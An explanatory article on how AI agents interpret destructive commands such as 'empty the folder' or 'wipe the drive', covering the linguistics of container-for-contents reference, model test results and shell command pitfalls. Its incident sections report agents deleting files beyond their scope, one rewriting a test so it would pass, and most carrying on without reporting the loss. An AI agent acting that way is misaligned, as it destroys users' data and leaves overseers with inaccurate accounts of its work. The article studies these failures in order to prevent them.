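# Container and Contents in Destructive Commands to AI Agents: "Empty the Folder", "Wipe the Drive"

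## What "empty the folder" and "wipe the drive" ask for

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, such as a command line, as well as write text. People give agents housekeeping work, much of which involves deletion, such as clearing the downloads, dropping old tables or wiping a spare drive. These requests name either a container (a folder, drive, queue, database or anything else that holds items) or its contents, and everyday English doesn't always make clear which of the two should be deleted. For example, "she drank the bottle" means that she drank what was in it. Linguists call this use of a container's name for its contents a kind of metonymy. People usually work out what is meant without noticing, but an agent has to turn the phrase into an operation on an exact set of items, called the operation's scope. If the scope is too wide, the agent destroys data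 the user wanted to keep.

Suppose a user types "empty the cache folder" to an agent that works on the website of a small shop. The project looks like this:

```
shop/                4,153 files in all
├── .git/              900 files  (history of the source code)
├── src/               140 files  (source code)
├── photos/          2,300 files  (customers' pictures, no other copy)
└── cache/             813 files
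    ├── 12 visible files
    ├── 1 hidden file
    └── thumbs/        800 files  (small versions of the pictures)
```

The website can rebuild everything in the cache, so the request is a harmless one if the agent gets it right.

### Four scopes

| Scope | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| The contents only | 813 files and the thumbs folder | An empty cache folder, and the rest of the project |
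| The contents and the folder | 813 files, thumbs and cache itself | The rest of the project |
| Some of the contents | 12 files, if the command takes only visible files at the top level | 801 files in the cache, and the rest of the project |
| A larger container | All 4,153 files, if the command takes the shop folder | Nothing of the project |

"Empty" fairly clearly refers only to the folder's contents. Deleting too little is usually the least harmful mistake, because the user sees 801 files still there and asks again. It does more harm if the user wanted somebody's picture permanently removed, or believes that a stale file is gone and spends the afternoon looking elsewhere for the bug it causes.

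Deleting the folder along with its contents loses no extra data, but other software may depend on the folder itself, including its name, owner and permissions. If the website writes thumbnails into the cache folder and has no code to create that folder, the next upload fails. Someone who recreates the folder by hand may give it default permissions that don't let the web server write to it. The repair takes a minute once someone knows the cause, but working that out from the error message alone takes much longer.

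Sometimes the user wants the container gone and the contents kept. Archives often unpack into a folder inside a folder, and a user who then says "get rid of the extra folder" wants the files moved up one level and the extra folder removed. An agent that deletes the folder without moving the files first deletes the files too.

Widening the command to a larger container is the most dangerous of these mistakes, because the damage doesn't depend on the value of what the user named. The cache was worth almost nothing, but the 2,300 photographs beside it have no other copy.

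"Wipe the drive" has the same four scopes, but the container always survives in one sense, because nobody wants the hardware destroyed. The phrase could mean deleting the user's own files, every file, or the file system too, the structure that lets the drive hold files. In security work, "wipe" can also mean overwriting the storage itself, which GNU's *shred* can do to a whole partition, a section of a disk that the computer treats as a separate drive. The disk is the larger container and may hold other partitions. If drives C and D are two partitions of one disk, an agent that wipes the whole disk to clear D also erases the operating system on C.

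An agent can also make the opposite mistake, deleting the container when the user named only the contents. Deleting a folder is a quick way to carry out "Delete these files", but the result is right only if the folder holds nothing else. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, in which an agent was given the location of a folder containing two to nine source files and one file from an unrelated project, and was asked to remove the file that did not belong. Across this and three other file-management tasks, agents removed files they had not been asked to remove in 8% to 24% of runs. Those figures cover two agent programs, smolagents and OpenHands, each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Coder-30B, all older models by now. Two of the other tasks involved moving code between files, so the rates are evidence that unrequested deletion was common in small,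 bounded jobs, but they don't measure how often agents deleted a whole folder instead of one file.

A user may also say "delete the folder" and mean it, but have forgotten what is in it. The GNU manual for *rm*, the standard Unix deletion command, gives an example. Programmers build software inside a throw-away copy of a system, and for convenience they sometimes make their real home folder appear inside that copy. They can easily forget to detach it, and deleting the copy then deletes everything in their home folder too. An agent can cause this loss even when it has understood the request and deleted the right folder.

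Ordinary hazards like these seem to cause a lot of real damage. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 72 incidents in which agents caused harm in actual use. In 62 of them, there was no attacker. The agent did the task it was given but missed something in its surroundings, such as a test database that was also the live one.

### How a sentence becomes a deletion

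A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, sends it the user's sentence and descriptions of the available tools. The model can reply with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself; other code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. Anthropic describes Claude Code, its coding product, as the harness that gives the Claude model file access, runs shell commands and handles permissions.

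For the cache request, the model's first tool call would probably be to list the folder. The harness runs the call and returns the output, and the model then writes a command that deletes something. The harness may check this command against a set of rules or show it to the user for approval before running it. The output goes back to the model, which either makes another call or reports that it has finished. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single session can include hundreds of these rounds.

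Harnesses have built-in tools for common jobs such as reading, editing and searching files, and a shell tool that runs any command. Among the built-in tools that Zhong and colleagues list for six major harnesses, only Cursor's include one named for deletion. In other harnesses, an agent will mostly delete things by writing a shell command. This matters because a shell command is a line of code, and the shell works out what that line refers to only when it runs.

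The resolved path is the full location that the command acts on. The word "cache" on its own means one folder if the shell is in the shop folder, and another folder or none if the shell is somewhere else. A wildcard stands for whatever files match it, a link can lead to a folder on a different disk, and a variable stands for whatever value it holds, possibly nothing. If the agent writes a command to delete everything below the folder named in a variable, and the variable is empty, the resolved path can start at the top of the file system. A user reading the command in an approval prompt would see the same text whether or not the variable is empty. Wang and colleagues ran their deletion tests in a real shell because an imitation would have hidden how the deletion command resolves paths.

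### Wrong referent and wrong path

A request can go wrong in two places between the user's sentence and the disk. Let $U$ be the set of items the user wants deleted, $P$ the set the agent plans to delete, and $C$ the set the command actually deletes. With a wrong referent, the agent chooses the wrong items, so $P$ differs from $U$. With a wrong path, the agent writes a command that deletes something other than what it planned, so $C$ differs from $P$. Either mistake can cause unwanted loss, which is whatever is in $C$ but not in $U$.

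For example, either error could delete the whole shop folder. The agent might decide that the user wanted a fresh start and delete the project, which is a wrong referent. Or it might plan to enter the cache folder and delete everything there, but a typing error makes the first step fail and the deletion runs in the shop folder instead, which is a wrong path. The disk looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart depends on evidence about $P$, which nobody can observe directly, and the best clue is usually what the agent wrote before it acted. If it announced that it would clear 813 files and keep the folder, and the drive is now blank, it understood the request correctly but ran a faulty command.

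The distinction is worth the trouble because the remedies differ. A question such as "Should I keep the folder itself?" brings $P$ closer to $U$. It has no effect on $C$: the user answers, and the faulty command misfires all the same. Displaying the resolved path before the command runs would expose an empty variable at once. It would do much less for the choice between emptying the cache folder and removing it, where the location on the screen could well be the same. (Neither helps the user who has forgotten what is in the folder. For that the agent would have to look inside and mention what it found.)

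The available counts give only a rough idea of how common wrong referents and wrong paths are. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files, and sorted them by cause. In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files the user had asked it to archive. In 50, it understood the task but went beyond its scope; one agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Both categories correspond roughly to wrong referents. In 27, the model understood the task but used the tool incorrectly, which corresponds roughly to a wrong path.

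Those numbers do not give a ratio for deletions, because the categories overlap and also cover overwritten files and leaked secrets, and "wrong goal" includes agents that rewrote a test so that it would pass. Zhong and colleagues also left out reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, so most cases in which the user forgot what the container held are probably missing. The catalogue by Wang and colleagues does not provide this ratio either. "Wrong target" is its most common cause of harm in actual use, at 23 of 72 incidents, but the label also covers wrong recipients and wrong amounts of money. It can also combine misread requests with misdirected commands, because their rule counts the deletion of a wrong database as a wrong target even if the task was unclear.

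Wrong paths may be rarer but do more damage each time. Zhong and colleagues illustrate incorrect tool use with two deletions. In one, faulty quotation marks in a command led to the loss of an entire drive. In the other, the agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, which the shell interprets as the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but the mechanism makes sense. A missing variable or stray quotation mark tends to cut a path short, and the shortened path refers to a larger container.

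### Why the recycle bin is usually no help

Most people have learned to delete things on computers that let them undo a deletion. Ramendik, Faure and colleagues (2014), who wrote the common trash can rules for free desktop systems, observe that users do not expect anything they delete to be permanently gone. They distinguish trashing, which moves a file to a holding area, from erasing, which removes it from the file system and frees its space. Under their rules, a trashed folder moves with its entire contents, so a user who trashed the whole shop folder by mistake could restore it.

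That protection comes from the program doing the deleting, and the standard command-line programs do not provide it. The Unix command rm erases files instead of moving them to the trash. On Windows, Microsoft's *How to bypass the Recycle Bin when deleting files* lists the command prompt as one way to skip the bin, and adds that files on a network location skip it regardless. Microsoft's *SHFileOperationW function (shellapi.h)* documents an older system function that programs can call directly. It deletes files permanently unless the calling program sets a flag that allows undo, and Microsoft warns that Windows ignores the flag if the program has not given the full path. ArchWiki's *Trash management* lists several command-line tools that move files to the trash. An agent could use one of them, but someone has to install it and the agent has to choose it over the usual command.

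A deletion that skips the bin may still be recoverable. It is irreversible only when neither the user nor the service provider can restore the data, and documentation differs on when that happens. Microsoft's *del* states that a file deleted with the Windows command cannot be retrieved. GNU's manual describes recovery after rm as usually possible, while a shorter GNU manual page says only that some of the contents might be recoverable, given enough expertise or time. Recovery can be possible because erasing a file normally frees its space without clearing it, so the data can survive until something else overwrites it. An agent that keeps working keeps writing files, which makes recovery less likely. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

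The outcome depends mostly on whether another copy exists. Even a deliberately overwritten file may survive in a backup or a mirror, as GNU's *shred(1)* cautions. In the shop project, the cache rebuilds itself, so deleting it permanently does little harm. The source code can be restored from the history in the .git folder. But that folder is inside the shop folder, so a command that removes everything in the shop folder also removes the history, unless someone has sent a copy to another machine. The photographs are lost even if the history survives. People often tell Git, the program that keeps the history, to ignore large or sensitive files, so the files it doesn't protect can be the hardest to replace.

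Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. Everything affected was lost in 23% of these reports, and only part of it in 17%, such as work the user had not yet saved to Git. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for instance from backups, and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored, so the share of permanent losses among all mistaken deletions is probably lower.

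## Container-for-contents reference in linguistics and in tests of language models

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), George Lakoff and Mark Johnson defined metonymy as using one entity to refer to another related to it, and considered it part of everyday thinking. Besides a container and its contents, the related pair can be a place and the people in it ("the stadium erupted") or a writer and the writer's books ("he read Ferrero").

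Günter Radden and Zoltán Kövecses (1999) suggested that a container's name so often stands for its contents because speakers are more interested in the contents. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, give the example "This is an excellent bottle", which normally praises the wine. Someone who asks an agent to "delete the cache" is probably also thinking of the contents, the stale files, and may not have thought about the folder. It is much harder to use the name of the contents for the container. "Mary broke the wine" is a strange way to report a broken bottle. So when a user names only the files, the wording gives an agent little reason to delete the folder too.

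### How the verb decides between the bottle and the drink

James Pustejovsky's theory of coercion, which Bonial and colleagues trace to a 1991 paper, describes how a hearer understands "drink the bottle" to mean drinking what is in it. The verb "drink" requires a liquid as its object, but a bottle is solid. The hearer therefore uses what they know about bottles, such as what they are made of and what they are for, to find something connected with a bottle that fits. Pustejovsky calls this knowledge the noun's qualia structure. Hearers interpret "begin the book" as "begin reading the book" in the same way, because "begin" requires an activity and books are for reading.

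"Break the bottle" doesn't trigger this shift in meaning, because bottles can break and the hearer keeps the ordinary meaning. The shift can also last for only part of a sentence. In "drink the bottle and put it in the recycling", "the bottle" means the liquid, but "it" means the glass bottle. Likewise, a user who tells an agent to "summarise the folder and then rename it" means the files in the first half and the folder in the second.

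Geoffrey Nunberg studied a wider family of cases called deferred reference, in which a word refers to something related to its usual meaning but not covered by it. A waiter who says that the ham sandwich is at table 7 means the customer who ordered it. Nunberg treats this as a transfer of meaning, in which "ham sandwich" temporarily means a person. In "I am parked out back", "I" still means the speaker, but "parked out back" comes to mean roughly "the owner of a car parked out back".

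The lecture notes *deferred reference* explain how Nunberg's condition of noteworthiness limits such transfers. The transferred property has to matter to whoever receives it. Where a car is parked matters to its owner, but who once drove it usually doesn't, so "Yogi Berra once drove me" can't mean that he drove the speaker's car. The condition doesn't apply to pointing. Someone can point at a copy of a newspaper and say "Murdoch bought that last week", meaning the company, because "that" has no descriptive meaning to transfer. Likewise, "Delete this", typed to an agent with a file open on the screen, could refer to the file, the folder or the whole project.

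Ward's *Equatives and Deferred Reference* (2004, reissued online in 2026) disputes the view that words change their meanings in these cases. It proposes that the context supplies a mapping instead. On this account, when a diner tells a waiter "I'm the pad thai", the mapping is between diners and dishes. The dispute makes little practical difference for an agent, because on both accounts the hearer needs facts from outside the sentence. For a deletion, those would include what is in the folder and what depends on it.

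### Is "empty the folder" metonymy?

"Empty the folder" is not container-for-contents reference by Pustejovsky's test. A folder can be empty, so the verb and the noun don't clash, and the hearer doesn't need to reinterpret "folder" as the files inside it. The command still requires removing the files, because a folder with files in it is not empty.

Levin and Rappaport Hovav (1991), in *Wiping the slate clean*, give grammatical evidence for this reading. They show that a set of English verbs that all seem to describe removal behave in three different ways. Doug can clear dishes from the table, or just clear the table. Kay can wipe fingerprints from the counter, or just wipe the counter. Monica can remove groceries from a bag, but "Monica removed the bag" cannot mean that she emptied it.

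The first group contains only "clear", "clean" and "empty". All three probably come from adjectives, and each specifies the state the place ends up in but not how it got there. Levin and Rappaport Hovav therefore class them with change-of-state verbs such as "cool" and "thicken". One sign of this is that the place can be the subject on its own, as in "the tub emptied", which is as good as "the coffee cooled". "Clean" fails this test, which they attribute to cleaning always needing someone to do it. Tubs and tables get into that state by having things removed, but on their analysis the removal isn't part of the verb's basic meaning.

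They were not writing about computers, but their point applies to deletion. A thing has to exist to be in a state. If an agent deletes the cache folder along with the files, no empty folder remains, so the agent hasn't emptied it. The agent can therefore tell from the verb that the folder should survive, without guessing at the user's unstated wishes.

The grammar also gives some guidance about how much to remove. Levin and Rappaport Hovav note that some dishes may remain after someone clears dishes from the table, but probably none remain after someone clears the table of dishes. Linguists disagree about what exactly causes this effect. If it carries over to file commands, deleting a few files could satisfy "delete files from the cache folder", but "empty the cache folder" would require deleting all of them, including hidden files. The "of" phrase can also narrow the request. A table cleared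 of dishes may still have a lamp on it, and "clear the folder of log files" covers only the log files.

"Wipe" belongs to a much larger group of verbs, including "scrub", "sweep" and "vacuum", that specify how someone acts on a surface but not the result. Someone can wipe a blackboard without getting it clean, wipe a table that had nothing on it, or even wipe polish onto a table. This meaning doesn't fit "wipe the drive" very well, where only the result matters. Levin and Rappaport Hovav describe other verbs from this group coming to describe a result instead. In "the school was shorn of his name", nobody used shears, and the verb means only that the school lost the name. The computing sense of "wipe" seems to have shifted in the same way. If so, the everyday verb is a poor guide to "wipe the drive". It does suggest that the drive survives, as a counter does when someone wipes it, but it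 doesn't indicate whether the file system survives.

### Verbs that take the thing destroyed

"Remove" describes causing something not to be at a place, but doesn't specify how, or what state the place is left in. Levin and Rappaport Hovav don't list "delete" or "drop", but "delete" follows the same pattern. One can delete files from a folder but can't "delete the folder of files", and "delete the folder" doesn't ordinarily mean emptying it. Unlike the bag that Monica removed, which still exists somewhere else, a deleted folder no longer exists. Levin and Rappaport Hovav mention in a note that some speakers accept "some ink spots remove easily", where "remove" means to make something disappear. That sense is much closer to what computer users mean by removing a file.

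Verbs such as "remove" affect a container's contents because they are inside it, even when the sentence doesn't mention them. If Monica removes the bag, the groceries in it go too. Deleting a folder likewise deletes the files in it, so "remove the extra folder" is risky when the user wants to keep the files.

Commands like "delete the cache" are hard to interpret because the user may well be using the container's name for its contents, and the verb doesn't show whether they are. "Drink the bottle" is easy because the literal reading is impossible. But a cache folder can be deleted, so a literal-minded hearer never notices the second reading. "This is an excellent bottle" is ambiguous in the same way, since the bottle itself can be excellent, but a listener at a dinner table has plenty of other clues, and a misunderstanding does no harm.

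The table below gives the most natural reading of some common commands. The rows for "empty", "clear" and "clean" draw on Levin and Rappaport Hovav; the other rows apply their approach to computing uses they did not examine.

| Command | Container | Contents | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the folder | Stays | All go | Little |
| Clear the queue | Stays | All go | Little |
| Clear the folder of log files | Stays | Log files go, the rest stay | Little |
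| Wipe the drive | Hardware stays | All go | Whether the file system goes too |
| Clean the folder | Stays | Some or all go | **Doubtful**: which items count as clutter |
| Delete the files in the folder | Stays | Files go | Whether subfolders and their files count |
| Delete the folder | Goes | All go | Little about the words; the user may have forgotten what is inside |
| Drop the table | Goes | All go | Little, in database use |
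| Remove the extra folder | Goes | Go, or move up a level | **Doubtful** |
| Delete the cache | Stays or goes | All go | **Doubtful**: whether the folder goes |
| Reset the database | Stays, or the software rebuilds it | All go, or return to a starting set | **Doubtful**: what the starting state was |

"Clean" deserves its mark. It comes from an adjective, so it should describe a result, but Levin and Rappaport Hovav found in *Manner and result* that it often behaves like a verb of manner. People associate cleaning with familiar routines, and in some uses "clean" means only going through the routine, without implying that anything ends up clean. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean the project" may just want it to run the usual script, with whatever effects that script usually has. Cleaning also differs from emptying. Someone who cleans a fridge throws out the spoiled food and puts the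 rest back, so an agent that treats "clean my downloads folder" as "empty my downloads folder" may delete files the user wanted to keep.

The meaning of "reset" depends on the container's earlier state. A test database might start with no records or with a standard set of sample customers, and "reset" can mean returning it to either state. An agent can't tell from the sentence alone which one the user means.

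### ConMeC and its forerunner

Researchers have tested language models on metonymy for some years, mostly by asking them to recognise it. Paolo Pedinotti and Alessandro Lenci published an early test, *Don't invite BERT to drink a bottle*, in 2020. (BERT is an early language model, tiny by current standards.) They wrote 509 pairs of sentences, such as "the man sips the glass" and "the man grabbed the glass". Language models represent each word in a sentence as a list of numbers, and similar lists tend to indicate similar meanings. If a model recognises the metonymy, its representation of "glass" should be closer to that of "wine" in the sipping sentence than in the grabbing one. The method needs a matching literal sentence for every metonymic one, and real text rarely contains such pairs.

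Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *ConMeC*, searched Wikipedia for the nouns and verbs from those pairs. A Llama model first suggested alternatives, so the search based on "sips the glass" also covered words such as "mug", "tankard" and "gulp". The search returned 108,408 sentences, from which they sampled 1,000 for each of six types of metonymy, including containers for contents and places for people. Two annotators decided whether the chosen noun in each sentence was metonymic. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

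Of the 1,000 container sentences, 226 were metonymic. In the rest, the noun referred to the container itself, even though Ghosh and Jiang had picked nouns and verbs likely to produce metonymy. Because of that selection, the figure isn't the rate for ordinary English.

In their best prompts, the model first assigned the noun to one of five categories (container, producer, product, location or general), then received questions written for that category. For a container, the questions included whether the word meant a container in this sentence (the "dish" in "satellite dish" does not), whether its meaning had shifted to the contents, and whether the sentence already named those contents. If the sentence named them, the model was to answer "literal". On Llama-3.1-70B, the two-step prompt raised accuracy to 78.1%, from 71.5% with a plain question.

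GPT-4o reached 82.6% with the same prompt, and a version of BERT that Ghosh and Jiang had trained on labelled examples from the dataset reached 86.6%. A program that answered "literal" every time would get about 71%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o detected only 60% of the metonymies. It did beat BERT on containers, where BERT detected 53% of the metonymies after training on all six types and 17% when trained without containers. BERT's overall lead therefore came partly from training on examples of each type, an advantage that wouldn't carry over to new kinds of container.

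One of Llama's mistakes shows that a model can mislabel a sentence even when it identifies what the sentence refers to. The correct label for "He also enjoyed a glass of whisky or wine while relaxing" was "literal", because the sentence names the drink. Llama worked through the questions and acknowledged that whisky and wine were mentioned, but still answered "metonymic". GPT-4o answered correctly, although it too had reasoned that "glass" referred to the liquid and changed course only at the question about named contents. Both models identified what the man drank but differed over a rule for classifying the sentence.

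ConMeC consists of descriptions from an encyclopedia, so it contains no requests to a listener, and a wrong label has no effect on the objects described. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can distinguish the deletion commands that matter. "Folder" is literal in both "empty the folder" and "delete the folder", so a model could label both correctly without working out that the folder survives only the first.

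Ghosh and Jiang also gave the models the sentences before and after each test sentence. Llama-3.1's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.5%. An agent usually has far more surrounding text, much of it irrelevant to the command. But this is weak evidence about current agents, because Llama-3.1 is an old model and three sentences of Wikipedia are not much like a working session.

### Tests on newer models

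Scores on general metonymy have since risen. In *MetFuse* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many metonymies a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The test sentences used places and institutions to refer to people, as in "Buckingham Palace officially pronounced Turing pardoned", and none used a container for its contents. All four models did slightly better, Gemini by less than a point, when the sentence had a more violent, metaphorical verb, as in "the newsroom butchered the actor". Ghosh and Jiang attribute this to the fact that butchering needs a living agent, so the reader has to take "the newsroom" to mean the journalists. This fits the contrast between "drink the bottle" and "delete the cache", where the metonymy is easier to spot in the first phrase because the verb clashes more clearly with the noun.

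In the best recent test of containers, by Bonial and colleagues, the task is to choose which of two sentences sounds more natural. One uses a container for its contents ("Mary drained the bottle"), and the other uses contents for their container ("Mary broke the wine"). According to linguistic theory, the first should always sound more natural. To rule out memorised phrases, Bonial and colleagues repeated the test with invented nouns. In one story, four sentences introduced a "glempkit" as something that Jim rinsed, placed on the stove, corked and lifted by the rim, and the fifth was "Then he sipped the glempkit." The competing story introduced "tropmir" as a substance and ended with Jim chipping it. Each test had 60 pairs, and random choice would score 50%.

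| | Familiar words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B (scored by probability) | 87% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base (scored by probability) | 80% | 65% |
| Two human annotators | not reported | 94% |

Bonial and colleagues conclude that the largest models approach human preferences. That conclusion is fair for Qwen3-32B, but its score is based on which sentence had lower surprisal, whereas the five models above it in the table had to choose an answer. GPT-5.4 did best of those five but was still 19 points behind the annotators on invented words. The drop from familiar to invented words matters for agents because workplaces use many private names. A team may call its message queue "Hopper" and its backup drive "the Attic", and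 an agent has to learn from context that these are containers.

The earlier analysis of verbs exposes a flaw in the familiar-word test. Bonial and colleagues count "drained the bottle" as metonymy, but Levin and Rappaport Hovav treat "drain" as a change-of-state verb whose object is the place, as in "the lifeguard drained the pool". On that view, "drained the bottle" is literal. A model that prefers it to "Mary broke the wine" may just be preferring an ordinary sentence to a bizarre one, which could account for part of the familiar-word score. "Sipped the glempkit" doesn't have this problem, since nobody can sip a solid object. The invented-word results also deserve more weight because they were the ones with a human score for comparison.

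Neither version tests whether a model understands what happens to the container. A model could pass every item without deciding whether the glempkit is still there afterwards, but an agent told to "delete the cache" has to decide whether the cache itself should remain.

A second experiment by Bonial and colleagues gives a reason not to rely on a model's explanations either. English speakers avoid putting adjectives like "asleep" before a noun, so they say "the cat that was asleep" and not "the asleep cat". People extend this habit, more weakly, to invented adjectives such as "asneld". The models did not, and GPT-5.4 tended to do the opposite. Yet when asked directly, models could sort the invented adjectives into the right class almost every time. Adjective placement is very different from file management, but an agent could plausibly show a similar gap, explaining correctly that emptying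 a folder leaves the folder in place and then writing a command that deletes the folder.

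## How files, queues, caches and databases separate the container from its contents

After an agent decides whether to keep the folder, it still has to choose a command. Most software written before agents has separate commands for emptying a container and for deleting it. However, some commands that seem to empty a container leave part of the contents behind, and a few affect data outside it.

### One folder and five commands

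Suppose the shop's cache folder also contains a link called "originals", which leads to the photos folder. A link is an entry that holds only the location of another file or folder. The table shows what five Linux commands do when someone runs them from the shop folder.

| Command | Cache folder | 12 visible files | Hidden file | thumbs (800 files) | Link | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
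| `rmdir cache` | Stays | Stay | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stay |
| `rm -r cache` | Goes | Go | Goes | Goes | Goes | Stay |
| `rm -r cache/*` | Stays | Go | **Stays** | Goes | Goes | Stay |
| `find cache -mindepth 1 -delete` | Stays | Go | Goes | Goes | Goes | Stay |
| `rm -r cache/originals/*` | Stays | Stay | Stays | Stays | Stays | **Go** |

The rmdir command removes only empty folders, so it can't delete the files in a folder. According to GNU's *rmdir*, any argument other than an existing empty directory is an error. That makes the command a good choice when a user asks an agent to "get rid of the extra folder". It removes the folder if the agent has already moved the files up a level, and fails without deleting anything if the agent forgot to move them.

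`rm -r cache` deletes the folder and everything in it, at every depth. The standard that defines the common Unix commands (The Open Group, 2024) requires rm to delete the contents first and the folder last, so an error about the folder can appear after the contents are gone. If a separate drive were mounted at the cache folder, rm would delete every file on the drive and then report that it couldn't remove the folder because it was busy. Someone could easily take that message to mean that nothing had been deleted.

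In `rm -r cache/*`, the star is a wildcard that the shell replaces with the names in the folder before `rm` starts. GNU's *Filename Expansion* explains that the star skips names beginning with a dot, which Unix treats as hidden, unless the user has turned on the `dotglob` setting. This applies only at the top level. Hidden files inside the subfolder `thumbs` would still be deleted, because `rm` deletes the whole subfolder.

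Sometimes the user needs the hidden file to stay. Git doesn't record empty folders, so programmers often put a hidden file, usually named `.gitkeep`, in a folder that has to exist in every copy of the project. If the hidden file in the cache is a `.gitkeep`, `rm -r cache/*` gives the better result because it leaves that file in place, although it doesn't strictly empty the folder.

Someone who does want the hidden file gone might try `rm -r cache/.*`, with a dot before the star. This is dangerous because every Unix folder has an entry "." for itself and ".." for the folder above, and a pattern that begins with a dot can match both. The command could then apply to the folder above the cache, which holds the whole shop. The Open Group forbids rm to remove either entry because of patterns like this. Eggert (2006) reported that GNU's version still tried to remove both entries when the user typed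 a slash after them, and fixed it.

The closest match to "empty the folder" is the `find` command, which searches a folder at every depth and can delete what it finds. GNU's *Directories* explains that the option `-mindepth 1` skips the folder named on the command line, so the command deletes everything inside that folder but not the folder itself. *Cleaning Up*, a page of the `find` manual, uses this option to delete empty folders from `/tmp`, the shared folder for temporary files, without deleting `/tmp`.

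`find` evaluates its options from left to right, so their order matters. `find cache -name '*.tmp' -delete` deletes the files whose names end in .tmp, but `find cache -delete -name '*.tmp'` deletes everything, including the cache folder, because it checks names only after deleting. The usual way to make `find` skip a subfolder is `-prune`, but *Cleaning Up* warns that this has no effect together with `-delete`. `find` has to delete the deepest files first, so it has already deleted the subfolder's contents by the time it reaches the subfolder.

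GNU suggests a trial run first, with `-print` in place of `-delete`, so that find only lists what it would remove. But this trial can mislead. Without `-delete`, find works from the top down and `-prune` takes effect, so the list omits the subfolder that the real command will delete. GNU recommends adding `-depth` to the trial so that it uses the same order as the deletion. An agent that left out `-depth` could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the subfolder was safe.

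### The same names on Windows

In the Windows command prompt, `del` deletes files and `rmdir` deletes folders. If the user gives `del` the name of a folder, it deletes the files directly inside and keeps the folder, so the container's name refers to its contents. Running `del cache` in the shop folder would remove the 12 visible files and leave the other 801. On Linux, `rm cache` without `-r` produces an error.

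The Windows rmdir command, like the Linux one, fails on a folder that contains anything. Microsoft notes that hidden and system files count, so a folder can look empty and still produce the error. The /s option deletes the folder and everything in it after asking for confirmation once, and adding /q skips the confirmation.

In PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, `rm and `rmdir` are names for a different command, `Remove-Item`. According to Microsoft's *Remove-Item*, the command asks for confirmation before deleting a folder that isn't empty, even if the user has switched confirmation off, unless the `-Recurse` option is used. So `rmdir cache` fails safely in the command prompt, but in PowerShell it deletes 813 files if the answer is yes. An agent that relies on `rmdir` failing needs to know which shell it is in.

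Exclusions are unreliable in PowerShell as well. If a user asks an agent to clear a folder but keep the pictures, the agent could write a command with `-Recurse` and `-Exclude *.jpg`. Microsoft warns that the exclusion then applies only to the top level, so the command deletes any subfolder and everything in it, including pictures.

### Why a wildcard depends on the current folder

`rm -r *` empties whichever folder the shell is in. Each of the two lines below is meant to enter the cache folder and empty it, but misspells the folder's name.

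```
cd cahce; rm -r *
cd cahce && rm -r *
```

In either case the cd command fails and the shell stays in the shop folder. With a semicolon, the shell runs the deletion anyway and removes 3,253 of the project's 4,153 files. The 900 files in .git survive because .git begins with a dot, but the photographs are lost. With a double ampersand, the shell runs the deletion only if cd succeeds, so it removes nothing. Naming the folder in the deletion command, as in `rm -r cache/*`, also avoids this mistake if the shell starts in the right place.

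An empty variable causes a similar problem. Here CACHE is meant to hold the folder's location:

```
rm -r "$CACHE"/*
rm -r "${CACHE:?}"/*
```

If CACHE has no value, the upper line becomes `rm -r /*`, where the slash is the top of the file system. GNU's *Treating / specially* explains that rm normally won't delete any directory that resolves to the top, which guards against accidents such as typing `rm -rf / tmp/junk` with a stray space. But the shell turns `/*` into a list of the folders inside the top folder, such as /home and /etc, and the check protects only the container, not these contents. In the lower line, the added `:?` makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty.

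A wildcard that matches nothing can do more damage than one that matches too much. By default, Bash (the most common Linux shell) leaves such a pattern unchanged, and rm reports that no file has that name. If the nullglob setting is on, Bash removes the pattern from the command instead, so `find cache/* -delete` becomes `find -delete` when the cache is empty. GNU find starts from the current folder when no location is given, so the command deletes everything there, including the shop's files.

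All of these mistakes are wrong paths, even if the agent has understood the request.

### Links and Windows junctions

The command in the last row of the first table deletes 2,300 photographs through a link. Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)* explains that rm removes a link and leaves its target alone if the link is the final part of the path, but that nearly every command follows a link that comes earlier. Given `cache/originals`, where the link comes last, rm removes only the link. In `cache/originals/*`, the link comes earlier, so the shell lists the photographs and rm deletes them. Emptying an ordinary folder is less destructive than deleting it, but emptying a folder through a link is more destructive than deleting the link.

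Links can also keep a command from deleting contents that the user wanted to delete. Suppose someone has moved the cache to a larger disk and left a link in its old place. `rm -r cache` removes only the link, so the website loses its cache folder and all 813 files still take up space on the other disk. `find cache -mindepth 1 -delete` doesn't follow the link either, so it deletes nothing. Because it also reports no error, an agent could report in good faith that it had emptied the folder.

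Windows has symbolic links too, and it also has junctions, which link one folder to another. Microsoft's *RedirectionGuard* (2025) notes that standard users can create a junction to any folder on the system, whereas symbolic links require administrator rights or a developer setting. Programs differ in whether they follow junctions when they delete:

- Ernes, a user of the build server Jenkins, reported that its option "wipe out workspace before build" followed a junction and deleted files that other jobs were using. The same kind of job on Linux left them alone.
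- *CMake "remove_directory" command is inconsistent on Windows*, a bug report for a build tool, shows its folder-removal command emptying the target of a junction. The Windows rmdir, which the report compares on symbolic links, removed only the links.
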